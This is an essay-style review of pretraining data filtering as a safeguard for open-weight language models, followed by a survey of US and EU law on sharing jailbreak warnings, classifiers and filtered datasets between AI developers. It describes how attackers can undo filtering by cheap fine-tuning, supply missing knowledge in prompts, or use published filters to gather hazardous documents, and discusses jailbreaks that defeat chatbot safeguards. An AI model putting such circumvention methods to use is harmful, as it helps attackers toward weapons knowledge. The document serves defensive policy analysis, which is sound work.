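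Ten thousand steps is not much training in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands, and suggest that the real obstacle is finding good training data. The WMDP papers and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. But an attacker wouldn't need the tests, and the papers came from PubMed, a public database, so collecting a similar set could cost far less.

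### Whether it works on larger models

Three studies from 2026 found that filtering training data weakens the targeted capability more as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, the largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual words and phrases instead, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, up to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern up to 3 billion parameters in protein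 models trained without viral proteins.

The evidence on how hard filtering is to undo is less encouraging. In the protein models, restoring the lost ability cost more as models grew, but still less than $80 for the largest. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to undo the filtering, in proportion to their original training. The two results may be consistent, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave protein models of every size the same amount.

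The largest of the 2026 experiments, on models with 7 billion parameters, gives the most reason for concern. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust from one model's training data. That model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they put the material back, the filtered model closed half the gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Their other experiments suggest that as a model's general ability improves, it needs less of the missing data to catch up.

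*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also argues that even complete filtering doesn't guarantee that relearning will be hard. Combining filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge may help. In *DETER* (2026), this made medical knowledge harder to restore, but only in models of up to about a billion parameters.

None of these models is close to the size of Inkling. On current evidence, filtering stops people who can't fine-tune a model or find the right papers, but it only delays a capable attacker and perhaps costs them a few hundred dollars. Builders still get more for their effort from filtering than from refusals.

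### What a leak costs

No filter catches everything. Marosi and Antal give a formula for how much a model learns when a share f of the relevant examples gets through:

odds(f) = f · odds(all) + (1 − f) · odds(none)

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, for models with the same general ability. The formula predicted results for a chess rule and for national capitals, but it needed adjustments for other skills.

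Suppose a model would get 80% of questions right with all the relevant data (odds of 4) and 20% with none (odds of 0.25), and that the odds rise linearly with the share of the data a filter misses. A filter that misses 2% would leave the model at about 25%, close to the 20% from a perfect filter, while one that misses half would leave it at 68%. Roland and colleagues found something similar when only half of their data had labels. On the subjects they had tried to remove, the filtered model did as well as an unfiltered model given 85% as much training.

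A filter that works in only one language can easily miss half of the dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered English web pages, and their list of English terms would catch little in Chinese or Arabic. An open-weight builder that trains on many languages would need a term list and a classifier for each, or at least for those with a large scientific literature.

### Anthropic's own experiment

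In August 2025, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which tested filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It compared six ways of finding harmful documents, from simple word matching to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet did best on the test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, but was too expensive to run on all the training data. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94, so Anthropic used that model instead.

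Filtering with the small model cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the trained model's above-chance accuracy. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

They also had Sonnet recheck what the small model had flagged. This should have made the filter more precise, but the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more harmful knowledge than one trained without filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which a model had written, were too different from real web pages. A small developer that receives a filter should therefore check it on a sample of its own data, even if the filter's published score is good.

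### Facts, skills and borrowed knowledge

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. An open-weight model connected to a search engine could find such passages on its own. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the attacker could then have searched without the model, so the model adds less to the danger.

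Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on skills. Thinking Machines argues that much of biology rests on particular findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, and that a model gets these from specific documents and can't easily work them out. Hacking depends more on general programming ability, which a builder wants to keep. Marosi and Antal's chess experiments show how a skill can survive filtering. Some of their models trained only on games in which nobody was in check. When these models first faced a check, they ranked the legal replies almost as well as models that had trained on thousands of checks, because they had learned most of what they needed from ordinary play.

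Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed, and the model became worse at predicting research papers about it. They did not test whether the model became worse at breaking into computers.

Filtering works poorly on bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic text, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators trained only on images labeled safe still produced some unsafe images, and further training on safe images made this more common.

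### What a frontier developer could hand over

Frontier developers have the experts and computing to build better filters than a volunteer project could. They could share this work in several forms.

| What the recipient gets | What it still has to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A list of terms | Search its own data | Removes many harmless documents |
| A filter model | Run the model and choose a threshold | Attackers can use it to find dangerous documents |
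| A cleaned dataset | Train a model on it | Shows competitors what the giver trains on |
| Filtering as a service | Send in its training data | Requires trust in a competitor |
| A model already trained on filtered data | Adapt it to its own purpose | The giver has to train and give away a model |

The last option would help the largest number of small developers, because few of them train a model from scratch. Most adapt someone else's model and inherit whatever knowledge it contains. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and 18 models, but the models are weaker than other open models of the same size, so they are more useful for research than for products.

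A cleaned dataset is probably the hardest thing to get from a company. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, says AI companies keep their training methods secret because of competition and copyright risks. A filter model reveals much less about a company's data.

Sharing data also gives the supplier influence over what other developers' models learn. *Position* (2026), a critique of how governments could use alignment techniques for censorship, warns that altering a public dataset can affect models without their developers' knowledge. Anyone who publishes a filtered dataset should therefore list the subjects removed, so that developers can tell whether it is missing virology or political history.

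### When the filter becomes a guide

A list of what to remove also shows what its makers consider dangerous. This risk seems small for the *Deep Ignorance* list. The paper prints 100 of the list's terms, and most are ordinary laboratory vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics", that would teach an attacker very little.

The greater danger is that an attacker could use the filter to collect the documents it flags, and so obtain the fine-tuning data that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would be hard to collect. Releasing a filtered version of a public dataset creates the same risk, because anyone can compare it with the original and see which documents are missing.

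The more harmless documents a filter removes along with the dangerous ones, the less useful the removed set is to an attacker. The main training data contained about 410 million documents. The term list alone removed about 35 million of them, most of which must have been harmless. One version with a stricter standard for removal took out only 0.94%, or about 4 million.

For the kind of biology in WMDP, publishing a filter probably adds little risk, because an attacker could build one from the published method. A frontier developer's filter for real weapons information could draw on much more sensitive expertise, so the developer should keep it private and offer it as a service. The developer could check who its customers are and turn away anyone who submits almost nothing but virology papers. It could also remove some harmless documents at random, so that customers couldn't be sure which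 ones the filter had flagged. At the computing cost estimated above, it could afford to offer this service free to many small developers.

Help with filtering has to come before training, because once a model has learned the material, the builder can only apply filtering by training it again from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract worth $476,000 for their training runs, and models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro presumably cost far more. Methods that remove knowledge afterwards are cheaper but weaker. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiments, models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then lost it. A frontier developer must therefore reach a builder months before release, when the builder may not want competitors to know its plans.

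### Who reports using it

OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models are the clearest example of filtering among large open-weight releases. According to their model card, quoted by Fortune, OpenAI reused an existing filter to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the training data. It could presumably share that filter with other developers. O'Brien and colleagues also list Google, for Gemma 3, and Meta, for Llama 4, among the developers that mention filtering. But they found that none of these companies explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

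A developer that reports filtering its training data for safety may not have filtered out information about weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Thinking Machines calls data filtering an open research question and did not list it among the steps it took before releasing Inkling. In an undated post in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien says that open-source developers have published little about data filtering.

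Filtering is more established in specialized biology models. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and ESM3-open's developers excluded many viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

### What honest users lose

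The main objection to filtering is that vaccine researchers need the same knowledge as people who want to make a weapon. In the experiments, filtering sometimes slightly damaged the models' knowledge of neighboring subjects. Rathi and Radford's models scored slightly lower on biology after medical text was filtered out of their training data. They also gave some confident but false medical answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer. Training the models to refuse medical questions largely fixed this, and models filtered word by word learned to refuse more reliably than unfiltered ones.

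Researchers can also restore the filtered knowledge. A vaccine laboratory can put the relevant papers in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on its own data for perhaps $100. Because knowledge is easy to restore, filtering is weaker against attackers, but it also hinders honest experts very little. It most hinders people who lack the data or skills to restore the knowledge, such as students and doctors in small clinics.

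The objection is stronger in cybersecurity. Hugging Face relied on GLM-5.2 to understand a break-in. A model that had never seen attack code might have been useless for this, and defenders in the middle of an attack have no time to fine-tune it on some.

A method from Roland and colleagues could serve both groups. It adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and trains the model so that most of what it learns about virology, for instance, ends up in the virology module. The builder can delete that module before publishing the weights. In their tests, deleting a module removed knowledge about as well as filtering did, and better when half the data had no labels. One training run also covered every combination of subjects, while filtering needed a separate run for each. A builder could publish the basic model and give the cybersecurity module only to vetted defenders, though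 if one of them leaked it, it would be permanently available to everyone.

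## Legal protection for companies that share

A frontier developer that filters another company's training data or sends it a list of working jailbreaks risks a lawsuit if something goes wrong. The recipient also takes a risk, because a warning it ignored could later be used against it in court. Cybersecurity companies had similar worries, and in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to address them. The Act protects the sharing of ordinary threat intelligence fairly well, but much of what AI developers might share seems to fall outside it.

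### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act protects the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things such as:

- hostile probing of a computer system
- a security vulnerability, or a way to exploit one
- a method of defeating a security control
- a trick that gets a legitimate user to let an attacker in
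- an attacker's remote control of a system
- the harm an incident caused or could cause

A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, is something applied to a computer system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability. Counterattacks that damage someone else's system don't count.

The U.S. Code allows organizations outside the federal government to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another, or with the government, for cybersecurity purposes. Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it, manually or with software, for personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, and remove what it finds. Both sides must guard the material against unauthorized access, and the recipient must respect any lawful limits the sharer sets, which would probably include a Traffic Light Protocol label. A volunteer project that pasted a restricted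 warning into a public channel would probably violate both the duty to guard the material and the sharer's limits.

In return, the U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving this material in accordance with the Act. Competitors don't violate antitrust law by exchanging it or helping one another with a threat. If a company gives an indicator to the federal government, regulators can't use it to take action against the company's lawful activities, although they can use it when writing new cybersecurity rules.

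The antitrust exemption doesn't allow price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans. The protection from lawsuits covers sharing information about an incident, but probably not the incident itself, so customers can presumably still sue a company whose carelessness let an intruder steal their records. Contracts also stay in force, so a researcher who signed a nondisclosure agreement with one AI developer probably can't rely on the Act to warn another.

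The Act does little about free-riding. Federal agencies can't require a company to supply indicators in order to receive them, and a small developer can't use the Act to demand a warning that a frontier developer gave to someone else.

### Applying the Act to AI safety

Congress wrote the Act years before chatbots became popular. The table below is therefore an interpretation of its wording, and a court could disagree.

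| What a developer shares | Position under the Act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The network address of someone attacking its servers | Clearly covered | It identifies hostile probing or remote control |
| A jailbreak prompt | Doubtful | It defeats a safeguard, but perhaps not a "security control" |
| A finding that a model helps with pathogens | Outside | The danger is to people, not to a computer system |
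| A donated classifier | Depends on what it detects | It has to protect a system to count as a defensive measure |

Even a network address is covered only when it relates to a threat, which the Act defines as an unauthorized effort to harm a computer system or its information. The Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. It would probably not cover sharing the address of a customer who kept asking a chatbot about poisons but never attacked the developer's servers.

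Jailbreaks are the hardest case. The Act defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. A jailbreak that gets a shop's chatbot to reveal other customers' orders defeats such a control, but one that gets it to explain how to make a toxin leaves the system and its data unharmed. A lawyer could argue that making a model break its own rules damages its integrity, but relying on that argument for a sharing program would be risky.

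A classifier that detects malicious code or attempts to hijack an AI agent is probably a defensive measure, but one that detects questions about explosives or self-harm probably isn't, even if both use the same underlying model. gpt-oss-safeguard is hard to classify because its purpose depends on the policy each user writes.

Supporters of a new law also think the Act leaves a gap. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page bill summary, current law allows companies to share information about cyber threats but has no equivalent protection for sharing information about AI threats. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes the same claim, though its authors advised the bill's sponsors.

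Sharing that falls outside the Act can still be legal, but before a developer publishes a classifier or warns a competitor about a jailbreak, its lawyers have to check whether other laws allow it. A frontier developer can afford that advice, while a volunteer project may keep the finding to itself.

### A law that keeps expiring

The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods, with lapses between some of them.

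| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress extended it to January 30, 2026 |
| February 3, 2026 | After another short gap, a new law extended it to September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A temporary spending measure moved the date to December 11 |
| December 8, 2026 | House lawmakers introduced a spending bill that would extend it again |

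The Act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The February law also applied retroactively to the 2025 lapse (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). That helped companies that had kept sharing, but they couldn't have known at the time that it would happen. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse and review how they share information.

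Most of those involved want a longer renewal. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one, and banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Paul will lose the chair when Democrats take over next year, which may make a deal easier.

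A sharing program for AI shouldn't depend entirely on a law like this. Its members could agree in advance which exchanges would continue if the law lapsed and which would pause. A small developer would need to know this before relying on the warnings.

### What a donor risks

Suppose a frontier developer gives a tutoring company a classifier to detect messages about suicide. The classifier works well in English but misses most such messages in Polish, and a pupil comes to harm. The family might sue both companies. The license may say that users accept the classifier as is, but the family never agreed to those terms. A court might then ask whether the developer had been careful, for instance by testing the classifier in Polish or warning the tutoring company that it hadn't.

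Publishing a tool's weaknesses is good practice, and it also helps protect the developer legally. OpenAI's warnings about gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, make it harder to argue that the company oversold it. Even if a classifier counted as a defensive measure under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the Act might not protect the company that shared it, because a court might distinguish a claim that the tool was faulty from a claim about sharing it.

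A donor probably takes on more legal risk by running a classifier as a service than by publishing it. The donor sees the messages, controls updates and could notice failures, so a court may expect more of it. This makes hosted filters less attractive to donors, although they are the safest way to help other developers prevent biological weapons misuse without revealing how the filter works. A contract could state what the donor checks, how quickly it fixes problems and who pays if the filter fails.

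A company could also face claims for disclosing personal data. A list of banned accounts may contain names, addresses and the contents of private conversations. If the Act covers the exchange, the company has to remove unrelated personal information that it knows about. If it doesn't, the company has to rely on ordinary privacy law, and a customer it wrongly accused of planning a poisoning might also sue for defamation. Companies can avoid much of this risk by sharing the method someone used but not the person's identity.

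### When a warning becomes evidence

Plaintiffs may use a warning against a company that received it and did nothing. For example, in March a frontier developer might email a small chatbot company about a jailbreak. If the company's only engineer is too busy to fix it, and a customer uses the jailbreak to plan an attack in June, the victims' lawyers could use the email to show that the company had known about the flaw for three months.

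Under the 2015 Act, receiving an indicator creates no duty to warn others or to act, and no one can sue over the receipt. But the Act doesn't require a court to ignore the warning when someone sues for negligence under another law, so it may not help much in such a case. If the Act doesn't cover the jailbreak, the company lacks even this protection.

This could discourage small companies from signing up for warnings. Let q₀ be the chance that a company has to pay damages after an attack if it had no warning of the flaw, and q₁ the chance if it did. If the company fixes a share f of the flaws it hears about before anyone exploits them, warnings reduce its expected payments only when

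(1 − f) · q₁ < q₀

Suppose q₀ is 10% and q₁ is 40%. The company must then fix more than 75% of the flaws to benefit. A company that fixes 90% cuts its risk per flaw from 10% to 4%, while one that fixes half raises it to 20%. Fixing half the flaws still benefits the public, so the law would discourage something useful.

A company that stays uninformed also takes some legal risk. The Act creates no liability for choosing not to take part, but a court applying another law could decide that a careful company would have signed up.

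Senders can make warnings easier to act on by including a fix, such as an updated filter, and by marking the few that are urgent. Congress could also protect recipients that respond within a set period by fixing the flaw or recording why they can't. Open-weight builders can't repair downloaded copies, so they should be able to qualify for this protection by warning users and the companies that host their models.

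### Antitrust law and cooperation on AI safety

American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Two developers that share details of a jailbreak probably face little legal risk under this rule. An agreement to delay their next models is much riskier, because it could look like a deal to restrict output. Just Security notes that public safety is a weak defense in such cases, even under the rule of reason.

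In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission tried to calm similar fears about cybersecurity. According to Just Security, they said in a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to companies sharing genuine threat information. The statement helped, but it couldn't stop lawsuits from private companies or claims under state law. Congress passed the 2015 Act 20 months later.

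The two agencies had issued no similar statement on AI by the summer of 2026. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. A company can ask either agency to review a plan in advance, but an answer often takes months, which is far too slow when companies need to share a jailbreak that already works. The government's new council for critical infrastructure also lacks a liability shield.

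There is some evidence that these worries affect what companies do. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only models already available to the public, and Lawfare suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators. But Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate implies. Companies that would rather not help their rivals may also be using antitrust law as an excuse.

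Most help for small developers should be easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement between frontier developers, because giving away a classifier doesn't restrict anyone. The legal risk comes from attaching conditions. If a frontier developer offered the classifier only to companies that agreed not to release a powerful model, the deal could look like a restriction on output. A promise to stay out of one line of business could look like dividing up the market, which Felstead (2025) lists among the antitrust concerns about cooperation between AI developers. But the economic research suggests that conditions can stop aid from speeding up a race. Asking recipients to test their models before release, while letting them decide whether to release, is probably much safer than either of these conditions.

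### The bill in Congress and its critics

On July 23, 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. A House version with nine sponsors went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would protect developers that share information, help one another or agree to delay a model in order to reduce certain risks. Those risks include:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
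- serious threats to critical infrastructure
- models that people can no longer properly oversee or switch off
- theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security

The pathogen finding would qualify, as would a jailbreak that gets a model to help with such weapons, but a classifier for self-harm would not. Small developers could use the protection too, but it covers only antitrust, so a donor would still need to consider the legal risks of faulty tools and personal data.

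The protection is also weaker than the 2015 Act's exemption. A company would have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and only to reduce one of the listed risks. It would also need internal controls to stop staff from using shared information for anything else. The single-purpose requirement could cause trouble for companies that fight distillation, since they are also protecting their sales. Before agreeing to a delay, companies would have to notify the Department of Justice, which could ask a court to stop conduct likely to increase the risks.

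*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption into the annual defense bill. AI companies have asked for a broad one that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

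Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption and preferred guidance from the agencies. One said industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another argued that guidance is easier to change than a law as technology changes. But the Chamber had asked about competitors that agree to slow down or coordinate releases. A law that protected only the sharing of warnings and safety tools would be much harder to abuse, so these answers are weaker evidence against it.

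*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states could permit this cooperation without Congress. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to private conduct that a state clearly authorizes and actively supervises. But supervision would require officials who understand AI safety, and they are hard to find.

### What the EU asks of small and open-source developers

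The European Union's AI Act relies more on imposing duties than on protecting companies that share. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source license, and publish its weights and basic information about it, are exempt from the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model.

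This exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model (including with adversarial attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Few volunteer projects train anything this large. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually takes on a model developer's duties only if it changes the model substantially. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold for this at fine-tuning that uses about a third of the computing used to train the original.

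The EU's voluntary code of practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. If a new model is similar to one that has already passed a full risk assessment, and at least as safe, its developer can rely partly on that earlier work and do less testing. The earlier model can come from another company, but the developer needs to know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to compare the two.

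A frontier developer could therefore save a smaller one a lot of work by sharing its risk assessment in confidence. The smaller developer would remain responsible for its own model and would have to show that the two models were similar. This would be easier if the frontier developer's model were open-weight, because the smaller developer could examine it directly.

The Act also affects donated tools. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, suppliers of components for those systems will need written agreements with the companies that use them. Free and open-source tools are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A small open classifier would probably qualify, but one built on a large language model might not. Neither the AI Act nor the code gives companies general protection from lawsuits or competition law when they share safety information.

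### A safe harbor in exchange for open weights

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed giving developers antitrust protection to cooperate on security in exchange for releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

The think tank, which favors free markets, argues that developers increasingly start with Chinese models partly because American companies release open weights irregularly. A small company can't plan a product around a model that may never get a successor. Regular American releases would also let many hosting companies compete on price. The main safety benefit for small developers would be a base model that outsiders had already tested.

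The most serious objection is Amodei's point that nobody can recall the weights after release, even if the evaluation missed something. A fixed schedule makes a miss more likely because it puts evaluators under pressure to finish on time. The trade also needs a rule for models that fail. A developer would push for a pass if failing meant losing its antitrust protection, but with no penalty, a developer that disliked open weights would have little reason to make its models safe enough to release.

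The condition could also reduce the cooperation it is meant to encourage. A company unwilling to publish its weights would get no protection for sharing a warning about biological weapons, although the public would benefit from the warning either way. Small companies with closed products would find the condition harder to meet, since their one model may be all they have to sell. They should be able to claim the protection without publishing anything.

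Others object to leniency for open models. Tech Policy Press opposes banning them but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like anyone else. The Manhattan Institute's plan partly meets this demand by requiring an evaluation, but only for companies that choose to take the deal. Critics of closed developers, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, worry instead that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

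An earlier proposal carries less risk. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to publish much smaller versions of their models after a delay. Researchers could learn about the larger models by studying the smaller ones, which would be less useful to attackers. But small developers would also get weaker models, and many would probably keep using Chinese ones.
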